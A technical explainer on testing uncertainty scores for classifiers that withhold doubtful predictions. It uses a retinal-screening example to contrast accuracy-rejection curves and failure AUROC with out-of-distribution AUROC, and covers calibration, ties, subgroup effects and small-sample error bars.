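# Accuracy-rejection curves as a test of uncertainty scores, and why out-of-distribution detection is not enough

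## Two questions asked of an uncertainty score

An uncertainty score is a number attached to a classifier's prediction, and the higher it is, the less one should trust the prediction. People use these scores to decide which predictions to act on and which to withhold. An eye clinic, for example, might let software grade its routine photographs and send the doubtful ones to a doctor.

Researchers test uncertainty scores in two main ways. One test checks whether wrong predictions get higher scores than correct ones. The other checks whether inputs unlike the training data get higher scores than inputs that resemble it. A score can do very well on the second test and still fail to find the classifier's ordinary mistakes, yet many papers report only that test and treat a good result as a sign that the score is sound in general.

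### The classifier and its score

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Suppose the eye clinic's classifier takes a photograph of a retina and picks one of three classes: healthy, early disease or advanced disease. It is a neural network, and it learned from thousands of photographs that doctors had labelled. For a new photograph the network first computes one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

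$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the classifier predicts the first class, healthy. The largest probability, 0.844, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It is a confidence score, meaning that predictions with higher values should be trusted more. Subtracting it from one gives an uncertainty score, 0.156, which ranks predictions in the reverse order.

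Softmax outputs are a poor guide to the chance of being right, even though they look like it. The exponential grows so fast that doubling three logits can lift the top probability from 0.844 to 0.98. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

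The MSP is only one possible score. Others use the whole set of probabilities or the raw logits, or measure how far the input lies from the training data in the network's internal representations. Any function that returns one number per input can be tested.

To put a score to work, the clinic sets a threshold $\tau$. If $u(x)$ is the uncertainty score of photograph $x$ and $h(x)$ is the predicted class, the system behaves as follows:

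$$m(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } u(x) \le \tau \\ \text{refer to a doctor} & \text{if } u(x) > \tau \end{cases}$$

This arrangement is called a reject option. The fraction of predictions withheld is the rejection rate, and the fraction kept is the coverage.

Such systems have been tested in simulation. Leibig and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, ranked a retinal classifier's test predictions by uncertainty. When they referred the most uncertain 20%, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, against about 87% when they picked the referrals at random. A more recent simulation, *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* (2026), started from 92.4% accuracy with no referrals and reached 98.2% on the remaining images when 20% were referred. At those rates, the classifier gets between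 seven and eight of every 100 images wrong, and between one and two of those errors remain among the 80 images it keeps. The dermatologist therefore reviews 20 images to catch about six errors, and the classifier had already classified the other fourteen correctly.

### Wrong predictions and foreign inputs

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For the clinic, ID means roughly the same cameras, the same sort of patients and the same three conditions. The model's prediction can be correct or incorrect on either kind of input, so there are four possible combinations.

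| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input (ID)** | The usual camera takes a sharp picture of a healthy retina, and the classifier predicts "healthy". | The usual camera takes a sharp picture of a retina with one faint lesion, a sign of early disease. The classifier predicts "healthy". |
| **Foreign input (OOD)** | A new camera adds a colour cast that no training photograph had. The patient has advanced disease, and the classifier predicts it. | The retina has a tumour, which is not one of the three classes. Every available prediction is wrong. |

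The photograph of the faint lesion is not unusual, so a check on how closely it resembles the training data would not flag it. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) give two reasons why such errors persist however much data one collects. The classes may overlap, so that near-identical inputs have different labels, or the true boundary between classes may have a shape that the chosen type of model cannot represent. They call it ambiguity rejection when a model withholds predictions in these regions, and novelty rejection when it withholds a prediction because the input is too unlike the training data.

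Novelty rejection can use a filter that runs before the classifier and takes only the photograph as input. Ambiguity rejection normally needs something from the classifier, such as its output probabilities, because it aims to find the inputs that this particular classifier gets wrong.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe the same distinction in terms of labels. Both tests label each test input 1 or 0. The failure label is 1 if the predicted class differs from the true class, and the outlier label is 1 if the input comes from outside the training distribution. Retraining the classifier changes some failure labels, because the new version makes different mistakes, but it doesn't change the outlier labels. A test built on outlier labels therefore doesn't take into account which predictions were correct.

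Outlier labels are also hard to assign. It is unclear whether a photograph from the new camera counts as foreign, or one from the old camera after a repair. Jaeger and colleagues call the question "highly subjective" for covariate shifts, which are changes in the input that leave the true class on the classifier's list. Most OOD benchmarks avoid the problem by drawing their foreign inputs from classes that the model never learned. The retina with a tumour would be near-OOD because it resembles the training data, and a chest X-ray fed in by mistake would be far-OOD. The classifier must get every such input wrong, so the lower-left cell of the table, for foreign inputs classified correctly, is empty. The upper-right cell still contains familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, such as the faint lesion, and a score does better on the benchmark by ranking them as safe.

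The outlier label is still useful for problems such as anomaly detection, as Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge, where there may be no classifier and the only question is whether an input is unusual. The eye clinic, however, wants to avoid wrong diagnoses. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that most inputs to a deployed system come from classes it was trained on, and that misclassifications among these inputs are widespread.

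### Counting pairs

The usual summary for both tests is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve shows how many true and false alarms a score produces as the threshold moves. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient has a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one.

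In their worked example, a single reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale. Pairing every abnormal scan with every normal one gives 2,958 pairs. A pair counts 1 if the abnormal scan has the higher rating, one half if the ratings tie, and 0 otherwise. The total is 2,642, and dividing by 2,958 gives an area of 0.893.

The same recipe gives the two measures for an uncertainty score $u$, again with ties counting one half:

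$$\text{failure AUROC} = P\big(u(\text{random wrong prediction}) > u(\text{random correct prediction})\big)$$

$$\text{OOD AUROC} = P\big(u(\text{random OOD input}) > u(\text{random ID input})\big)$$

A failure AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means that the score tends to rank correct predictions as more uncertain than errors. Researchers usually compute failure AUROC on in-distribution (ID) test data alone.

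In a set of seven photographs, five are familiar and two are foreign. The classifier grades four of the familiar ones correctly, with uncertainty scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and one incorrectly, with a score of 0.15. The foreign photographs score 0.60 and 0.80. Both score higher than all five familiar ones, so all ten pairs are in the right order and the OOD AUROC is 1. The wrong prediction scores higher than only two of the four correct ones, so the failure AUROC is 0.5. On a day with no foreign photographs, a clinic that used this score to refer the most uncertain photographs first would send the doctor two correctly graded ones before the wrong one.

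Neither number depends on how common errors or foreign inputs are. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing scores across datasets, but it also means the clinic cannot work out from AUROC alone how many errors will get past the threshold.

### Ranking is not calibration

Both AUROCs depend only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. A confidence score is calibrated if 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level.

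Suppose the clinic's confidences are calibrated and someone squares them all. Confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.81, 0.64 and 0.36. Predictions that had a confidence of 0.8 now have 0.64 but are still right 80% of the time, so the confidences are no longer calibrated. Squaring doesn't change their order, so both AUROCs stay the same, and a clinic that refers its least confident 20% still refers the same patients.

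Conversely, a score can be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to refer. If the classifier is right 87% of the time, a confidence of 0.87 on every prediction is perfectly calibrated for data of the same kind, but it gives no way to rank one case above another.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show that a real network can do well on one of these properties and badly on the other. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their classifier's wrong predictions had an average MSP of 80%, so MSP was badly misleading as a probability of being right. But correct predictions tended to have an even higher MSP, which gave a failure AUROC of 0.93.

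Ranking is enough for the clinic to decide which patients to refer. As Jaeger and colleagues explain, the threshold can be chosen on a separate set of labelled cases, either to refer a fixed share of patients or to keep the error rate on the rest below a target such as 5%. Neither method requires the score to be a probability. Calibration matters when a doctor will see "80% confident" on a screen and act on it.

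When a computer calculates the softmax, it can round top probabilities close to 1 to exactly 1, which erases the order that exact arithmetic would preserve among them. Jaeger and colleagues found this in an accurate vision transformer classifier on CIFAR-10 at ordinary 32-bit precision. Switching to 64-bit raised the failure AUROC of the MSP from 0.86 to 0.95 without changing the model.

### How the two tests grew apart

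C. K. Chow studied the reject option in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then described the best possible rejection rule and a general relation between the share of inputs a system rejects and the errors it still makes. By the 1980s, researchers were also working on rejecting novel inputs. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel tested one baseline, the MSP, on both problems. On CIFAR-10 it seemed to work for both, scoring 0.93 for detecting errors, 0.95 for detecting photographs of scenes from another dataset and 0.97 for detecting random noise.

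In other results from the same paper, however, performance on one test was a weak guide to performance on the other, even for a score as simple as the MSP. For a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the MSP reached 0.96 at detecting errors but only 0.61 at detecting words from weblogs, which are close in style to the training text. For a classifier of film reviews, it reached 0.82 on errors and about 0.95 on reviews of other products.

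Research nevertheless split into largely separate fields. In 2022 Jaeger and colleagues described four, all of which claimed to make classifiers safer to use. Misclassification detection reported failure AUROC, and OOD detection reported OOD AUROC. Selective classification measured the error rate among the predictions a system keeps, while uncertainty quantification favoured measures that mix ranking with calibration. A method from one field could go years without being compared with its natural competitors from another.

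For the eye clinic, the most direct test is to rank familiar predictions by uncertainty, withhold the most uncertain and see whether accuracy on the rest goes up. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed plotting the result as a curve, with medical classifiers in mind. A high OOD AUROC cannot replace that curve, because the best score for detecting foreign inputs is in general not the best score for detecting errors. Zhu and colleagues found that many popular OOD detection methods separate correct from wrong predictions less well than the plain MSP does, largely because of how those methods build their scores. A clinic that expects both faint lesions and unknown diseases therefore has to test for both.

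## Drawing the curve and reading its shape

An accuracy-rejection curve (ARC) plots a classifier's accuracy on the predictions it keeps against the fraction it rejects. The curve climbs as soon as rejection starts if the uncertainty score is good at identifying mistakes, and stays roughly level if the score is unrelated to them.

### The procedure

1. Fix the classifier. Another classifier makes other mistakes, and the curve would then no longer test the score alone.
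2. Collect labelled in-distribution (ID) test inputs that played no part in training the classifier or tuning the score.
3. Run the classifier on every input. Record the uncertainty score and whether the prediction was correct.
4. Sort the predictions from most to least uncertain.
5. Compute the accuracy on the full set. Then reject the most uncertain prediction, recompute the accuracy on the rest, and continue down the list.
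6. If several predictions have the same score, reject them together.
7. Stop before the kept set is too small to give a trustworthy accuracy.

*CUSP* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in groups of cooperating AI models, gives step 5 as a formula. Let $N$ be the number of test predictions in sorted order, and let $f_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is correct. After $k$ rejections the accuracy is

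$$A_k = 1 - \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N} f_i$$

A risk-coverage curve shows the same information, but it plots the error rate on the kept predictions against the coverage, so the curve is flipped both vertically and horizontally. *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms* (Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar curve used in biometrics, the "error versus discard characteristic", which shows how recognition errors change as a system discards the worst face images or fingerprints.

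### Ten predictions

Suppose the eye clinic tests its classifier on ten photographs and ranks the predictions from most to least uncertain. The first and third predictions are wrong, and the other eight are correct.

| Rejected | Kept | Accuracy with this score | Accuracy with a perfect score | Average accuracy with a random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 80% |
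| 2 | 8 | 87.5% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 4 to 9 | 6 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The dip in the third row comes from the second photograph, which the classifier had graded correctly.

A perfect score puts both errors first. If $a$ is the accuracy without rejection, the perfect curve is

$$A^*(r) = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{1-r}\right)$$

It reaches 100% when the rejection rate $r$ equals the original error rate, here 20%. No score can do better with this classifier.

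A random score gives a flat line only on average. If the clinic keeps two of the ten photographs at random, there is a 62% chance that both predictions are correct, a 36% chance that one is, and a 2% chance that neither is. The average accuracy is 80%, but a single random curve can be far from that. Schlett and colleagues drew 100 curves from random scores for a system with a 5% starting error, and only the mean of those curves stayed close to 5%.

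Tied scores need care because the order in which tied predictions are rejected can change the curve. Suppose the score had given the first four photographs the same value, and the software leaves tied predictions in the order of the data file. If the two errors come first in the file, the clinic gets the perfect curve. If the two correct predictions come first, accuracy falls to 77.8% and then 75% before it recovers. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) breaks exact ties by the original sample order. This is reproducible, but it is safe only if the order of the file is unrelated to which predictions are correct.

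Schlett and colleagues discard tied items together and recommend drawing the curve as steps. In *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, Koul, Phielipp and Fern (2022) join the points with straight lines instead. They argue that a system could reach any point on the line by choosing at random between two thresholds. In the example with four tied photographs, the line rises from 80% accuracy at no rejection to 100% at a rejection rate of 40%, passing through 90% at a rejection rate of 20%. Rejecting two of the four at random leaves an average of seven correct predictions out of eight, or 87.5%. The straight line therefore slightly overstates accuracy, as it does wherever the curve rises across a tie.

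A score with many ties also gives the clinic few coverage levels to choose from. A score with three distinct values, for example, allows only three levels above zero. Koul and colleagues measure this as "coverage resolution" and prefer the score with more levels when all else is equal.

### When the curve rises

Suppose the system keeps $n$ predictions with accuracy $A$ and then rejects one more. Let $c$ be 1 if the rejected prediction was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The accuracy changes by

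$$\frac{A - c}{n-1}$$

Rejecting an error raises the curve, and rejecting a correct prediction lowers it unless all the kept predictions are correct. So a curve drawn one prediction at a time can avoid every dip only if the score ranks all errors as more uncertain than all correct predictions.

Papers often describe the ideal less strictly. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) associates reliable uncertainty estimates with a monotonically increasing curve, and Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*, expect accuracy to increase with the number of abstentions. On real test data, this pattern can hold only as an overall trend. González-García and colleagues divided their curves into bins and counted the share of bins in which the curve did not fall. Across 59 datasets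 with at most ten classes, even the best uncertainty scores averaged about 78%.

To describe the trend, imagine a test set so large that single predictions no longer matter. Let $q$ be a prediction's rank, running from 0 for the most uncertain to 1 for the least, and let $m(q)$ be the accuracy of the predictions around that rank. At rejection rate $r$ the system keeps the ranks from $r$ to 1, so its accuracy is the average of $m$ over that stretch:

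$$A(r) = \frac{1}{1-r}\int_r^1 m(q)\,dq$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-r$ and differentiating gives

$$(1-r)A'(r) - A(r) = -m(r)$$

and therefore

$$A'(r) = \frac{A(r) - m(r)}{1-r}$$

The curve rises where the next predictions to be rejected are less accurate than the kept set as a whole, stays flat where they are equally accurate, and falls where they are more accurate.

The curve becomes more sensitive towards the right because accuracy is calculated over fewer remaining predictions. If the next predictions rejected are ten percentage points less accurate than the kept set, rejecting another 1% of all predictions raises accuracy by about 0.2 points at a rejection rate of 50%, and by about one point at 90%. A steep right-hand end therefore doesn't necessarily mean the score has become better at finding errors there.

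If $m$ rises everywhere, the curve rises everywhere too, because the average accuracy of the ranks above $r$ is then higher than the accuracy at $r$. But the curve can rise everywhere even when $m$ does not. The table below shows three scores for a classifier with 80% accuracy, with the predictions divided into fifths.

| Score | Accuracy in each fifth, most uncertain first | Accuracy after rejecting 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% |
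|---|---|---|
| Two fifths in the wrong order | 60, 80, 70, 90, 100% | 80, 85, 86.7, 95, 100% |
| Barely informative | 78, 79, 80, 81, 82% | 80, 80.5, 81, 81.5, 82% |
| Finds one bad group | 40, 90, 90, 90, 90% | 80, 90, 90, 90, 90% |

None of these curves falls, but the score in the first row rejects a fifth with 80% accuracy before a fifth with 70% accuracy. Swapping them would lift the accuracy at 40% rejection from 86.7% to 90%. The barely informative score has an $m$ that rises throughout, yet a clinic that used it to refer 40% of its patients would gain only one percentage point of accuracy. The score in the last row might have picked out the photographs from one faulty camera. Once the clinic has rejected those, the score is no better than chance.

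A rising curve is therefore weak evidence for a score. How far the curve rises and how close it comes to the perfect curve matter much more. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) compares several measures, all of which produced monotone curves on the selected datasets. The paper concludes from this that all are viable, but it also describes the curves as a coarse visual check that doesn't allow rigorous statistical comparison.

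The accuracy of the rejected predictions is often easier to interpret. Between two points on a curve, at rejection rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, it is

$$\frac{(1-r_1)A(r_1) - (1-r_2)A(r_2)}{r_2 - r_1}$$

In the skin-lesion simulation from the previous section, the formula gives an accuracy of 69% for the fifth of the images that went to a dermatologist, against 98.2% for the rest. If a rejected slice has nearly the same accuracy as the remaining predictions, the score does little to separate correct predictions from wrong ones at that point.

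### Chow's guarantee

Theory guarantees that the curve never falls if the true probability of every class is known for every input and is used both to predict and to reject. The best classifier then predicts the most probable class, and the best uncertainty score is the probability that this prediction is wrong. Chow's rule rejects an input when that probability is above a threshold. Sorting by this score puts $m$ in increasing order, so $A$ cannot fall.

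The relation that Chow derived in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* concerns a slightly different error rate, the fraction of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong:

$$E(r) = \int_r^1 \big(1-m(q)\big)\,dq = (1-r)\big(1-A(r)\big)$$

According to Nadeem and colleagues, Chow showed that the error rate decreases monotonically as the rejection rate increases. But $E$ falls even when the system rejects inputs at random, so only the accuracy on the kept predictions shows whether the score helped. For example, a clinic with 80% accuracy that refers a random half of its patients cuts its wrong diagnoses from 20 to 10 per hundred patients, but the diagnoses it still makes are no more accurate than before.

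The relation also implies that each further rejection removes, on average, a number of errors equal to the rejected input's probability of being wrong. Ten more rejections remove about five errors at a threshold of 0.5, but only half an error at 0.05. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes these diminishing returns, with the tradeoff most effective at the start.

Real classifiers only estimate the class probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's derivation assumes complete knowledge of these probabilities, which are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The curve is then also not guaranteed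 to rise. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) claims only that rejecting more will usually, but not always, reduce the error rate on the rest.

### When the overall curve misleads

A curve can rise for the whole test set while it falls for some of the people in it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained classifiers on five datasets where a misleading cue is correlated with the label. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube. A classifier can learn to rely on the tube and then fail on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

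Overall accuracy rose with rejection on all five datasets. For the group with the lowest starting accuracy, the results were much worse:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict hair colour, the group's accuracy fell as rejection increased.
- On the chest X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it rose at some rejection rates and fell at others.
- On sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system rejected half of all inputs. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

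Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the prediction's confidence if it is correct and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. At a confidence threshold $\tau$, the system keeps correct predictions with margins above $\tau$ and wrong ones with margins below $-\tau$. They proved that if the distribution of margins is symmetric and its left half satisfies a condition that bell curves meet, accuracy rises with the threshold when the starting accuracy is at least 50% and falls when it is lower.

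If the margins in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a group with an average margin of 0.84 starts at 80% accuracy and reaches 93% at $\tau = 1$. A group with an average margin of −0.25 starts at 40% and drops to 32%, because more of its confident predictions are wrong than right. If most patients belong to the first group, the overall curve will still look good. Jones and colleagues tested a remedy, which was to train the classifier to do well on its worst group. Rejection then helped every group, but the method needs group labels during training. If a test set has group labels, it is worth drawing a separate curve for each group.

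Rare diseases cause a similar problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the classifier correctly diagnoses 30 of them and 940 of the 950 healthy patients, an accuracy of 97%. The clinic refers the 40 patients whom the classifier called ill (30 of them correctly) and 60 whom it correctly called healthy. Accuracy on the other 900 rises to 97.8%, even though the classifier called all 20 ill patients among them healthy. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) calls accuracy-rejection curves inappropriate for such imbalanced data. It suggests plotting precision (the share of "ill" predictions that are correct) or recall (the share of ill patients that the classifier finds) against the rejection rate instead.

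### Comparing two classifiers

Nadeem and colleagues introduced the curve to compare whole classifiers. They worked with microarray data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample but usually cover no more than about a hundred patients. They found that adding a reject option can change how classifiers rank by accuracy. Other researchers had ranked classifiers by their accuracy on all samples and assumed that the ranking would stay the same.

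They compared five classifiers: linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, support vector machines with a linear and a radial kernel, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They built the curves from each classifier's class probabilities. Most of the data were synthetic. Each synthetic sample had 20 informative features and 380 noise features, and a statistical test selected 20 of these 400 features for the classifier. Training sets had 50, 100 or 200 samples, and test sets had 10,000. Some experiments took the parameters of the synthetic data from real cancer datasets. The researchers also drew curves for three real datasets, on lymphoid, colon and breast cancer.

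They found three relations between the curves of two classifiers:

- **Crossing:** one classifier is better at low rejection rates and the other at high ones.
- **Diverging:** the two are about equally accurate without rejection, but one improves faster.
- **Evenly spaced:** the gap stays about the same at every rejection rate.

With five classifiers, one experiment could show more than one of these patterns. In 90 experiments on generated data, the researchers counted 43 cases of crossing, 64 of diverging and 22 of even spacing. Accuracy without rejection leads to the same choice of classifier at every rejection rate only when the curves are evenly spaced.

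In one experiment with 50 training samples, the support vector machine with a radial kernel had an accuracy of about 87% without rejection, and the random forest had 85%. At a rejection rate of 50%, the forest was more accurate. The forest started with about two more errors per hundred samples, so to have fewer errors in the half it kept, it must have rejected at least two more errors than the support vector machine did. It was therefore better at ranking its errors as uncertain.

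A clinic would use such a plot in one of two ways. If it knows how many patients its doctors can see, it compares the curves at that rejection rate and picks the highest. If it has a target accuracy, it picks the curve that reaches the target with the fewest rejections.

The synthetic results are solid, since 5,000 of the 10,000 test samples remain after 50% rejection and the researchers averaged over 100 repetitions. The real datasets are far smaller. The lymphoid cancer data cover 77 people, so about 38 remain after 50% rejection, and a single error changes the accuracy by more than two and a half percentage points. Repeated cross-validation reuses the same patients and cannot remove that uncertainty, so the crossings on the real-data plots are much weaker evidence.

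### Why reject by fraction

The horizontal axis can instead show the confidence threshold, so that the point at 0.9 gives the accuracy on predictions with confidence above 0.9. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) advise against this in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, because such curves depend too much on the actual confidence values.

Their argument concerns the softmax temperature, a number $T$ that divides all logits before the softmax. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.844 at $T = 1$ but only 0.63 at $T = 2$. A threshold of 0.8 would keep the prediction at $T = 1$ and reject it at $T = 2$, although the classifier and its predicted class are the same. Networks implicitly learn different temperatures during training, so the same threshold keeps different numbers of predictions from different models.

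Suppose two versions of a two-class model differ only in temperature. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the less confident version keeps 30 of 100 predictions and gets 29 right, an accuracy of 96.7%. The overconfident version keeps 80 and gets 74 right, an accuracy of 92.5%. Both rank the predictions identically, so they have the same accuracy-rejection curve. Their accuracies differ here only because the threshold keeps a different number of predictions from each.

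Ashukha and colleagues write that rejecting by fraction makes the curves "less sensitive" to temperature. Some sensitivity remains with three or more classes, because temperature can change how predictions rank by top probability. For example, logits of 10, 8.6 and 0 give a top probability of 0.80, and logits of 10, 8 and 8 give 0.79. At half the temperature, the values are 0.94 and 0.96, so the second prediction ranks higher.

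Patients arrive one at a time in daily practice, so the clinic still has to use a labelled sample to turn the rejection rate it picks from the curve into a threshold on the uncertainty score.

### The right-hand end

As the rejection rate grows, the kept set shrinks and its accuracy becomes harder to estimate. If the true accuracy on $n$ kept predictions is $A$, the binomial standard error of the observed accuracy is

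$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

For a test set of 1,000 and a true accuracy of 95% throughout, this gives:

| Rejection rate | Predictions kept | Standard error | Effect of one more error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.1 points |
| 50% | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 90% | 100 | 2.2 points | 1 point |
| 98% | 20 | 4.9 points | 5 points |

Neighbouring points on the curve also share most of their predictions, so noise can look like a trend. If the most confident prediction is wrong and every other kept prediction is correct, the accuracy is 99% with 100 kept, 95% with 20, 80% with five and 0% with one. A single mislabelled photograph could produce this drop, even though it looks as if the score breaks down at high confidence. Schlett and colleagues show a real example from face recognition in which the error rates "explode" near the end of the curve.

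When the kept set contains no errors, the standard error formula gives zero, so it isn't useful. The exact Clopper-Pearson binomial limit still works. With no errors among $n$ predictions, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. That is 3% for 100 predictions, 14% for 20, and 35% for the seven predictions that reached 100% accuracy in the clinic's small example.

These limits hold only if the clinic fixed the threshold before looking at the results. If it picks the best of several points on the curve, it needs a higher limit. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, divides the permitted chance that the limit is wrong by the number of candidate thresholds. With 20 candidates, 100 kept predictions and no errors, this raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3% to 5.8%.

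The number of predictions needed depends on the precision required. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives an upper bound of $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$ on the chance that the observed error rate on $n$ kept predictions differs from the true rate by more than $\epsilon$. Under this bound, 95% confidence that the observed rate is within five percentage points of the true rate requires about 740 kept predictions. The bound is cautious because it assumes nothing about the accuracy, and fewer predictions are enough when accuracy is high.

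Nadeem and colleagues state that all accuracy-rejection curves reach an accuracy of 100% at a rejection rate of 100%. Koul and colleagues likewise start their risk-coverage curves at zero risk for zero coverage. These endpoints are only a convention, because with nothing left to classify, the accuracy is zero divided by zero. As the rejection rate nears 100%, the curve approaches $m(1)$, the accuracy of the most confident predictions, which can be well below 100%. If 3% of the labels are wrong even for the clearest photographs, the curve for a classifier that grades all of those photographs correctly will approach 97%.

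The convention also makes bad scores look better than they are. Suppose the clinic's score had ranked the ten photographs in the worst possible order, so that all eight correct predictions were rejected first. Accuracy would be 0% with two photographs left and 0% with one, but a line drawn to the conventional endpoint would then rise to 100%. *CUSP* avoids this by ending its calculation at the last kept prediction. A plot should usually end well before that point. In biometrics, Schlett and colleagues consider discarding more than about 30% unrealistic, and a clinic whose doctors can see only a fifth of the patients has little use for the curve beyond 20%.

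## Why a high OOD detection score does not settle the matter

An accuracy-rejection curve requires the true class of every test input. OOD AUROC requires only a set of in-distribution inputs and a set of OOD inputs, and it is the standard measure in OOD detection research. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed the field's metrics in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and found no paper that left it out. Yet a score with a perfect OOD AUROC can still assign lower uncertainty to every misclassified in-distribution input than to any correctly classified one.

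### Fifteen photographs

Suppose the eye clinic tests two uncertainty scores on ten familiar photographs and five foreign ones, which show a disease the classifier never learned. The classifier grades eight of the ten familiar photographs correctly.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Order, most uncertain first | 5 foreign, 8 correct, 2 wrong | 2 wrong, 3 correct, 5 foreign, 5 correct |
| OOD AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
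| Failure AUROC on familiar photographs | 0 | 1.0 |
| Familiar accuracy with no rejection | 80% | 80% |
| After rejecting 1 of the 10 familiar | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| After rejecting 2 | 75% | 100% |
| After rejecting 5 | 60% | 100% |
| After rejecting 8 | 0% | 100% |

Score A ranks the foreign photograph above the familiar one in all 50 pairs, so its OOD AUROC is a perfect 1. Score B ranks each foreign photograph above only the five familiar ones at the bottom of the list, so it gets 25 pairs right and its OOD AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. But on a day with only familiar patients, a clinic would do better to refer people at random than to use score A.

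This can happen because OOD AUROC never compares two familiar inputs with each other. If the five foreign photographs all rank above the ten familiar ones, the OOD AUROC is 1.0 regardless of how the familiar ones are ordered.

Real scores are not arbitrary, so a score that is good at one task might tend to be good at the other. Whether to expect this depends on how similar the ideal scores for the two tasks are.

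### The best score for rejecting errors

For a fixed classifier $h$, the conditional risk of an input $x$ is the expected loss of its prediction:

$$r(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ell(y, h(x))$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $y$ for input $x$, and $\ell$ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, $r(x)$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong.

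Suppose the clinic can refer a fixed number of patients. Its current rule keeps a prediction with a 30% chance of being wrong and refers one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors among the kept predictions by 0.2 without changing the number of referrals. The clinic can repeat such swaps until no kept prediction has a higher risk than a referred one. It then rejects the predictions with the highest conditional risk, and no other rule with the same rejection rate has a lower expected error rate.

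Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove the general version, which may require choosing at random among inputs exactly at the threshold. They show that the conditional risk is also the best score when the clinic wants to refer as few patients as possible at a target error rate, or when it assigns a penalty to each referral. Their result holds for any fixed classifier, however poor, whereas Chow's guarantee concerned the best possible one. They call an uncertainty score "proper" if it preserves the conditional risk's ordering of inputs. They also show how to learn such a score from labelled examples, for instance by training a second model to predict the classifier's loss.

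Even this ideal score usually falls short of the perfect curve. If 100 near-identical photographs come from 70 eyes with early disease and 30 healthy eyes, the prediction "early disease" has a risk of 0.3 for each photograph. No score that depends only on the photograph can pick out the 30 mistakes.

### The best score for finding foreign inputs

For OOD detection, the ideal score is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common an input is among foreign data and among familiar data:

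$$g(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags a familiar input. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most foreign inputs at any given false-alarm rate.

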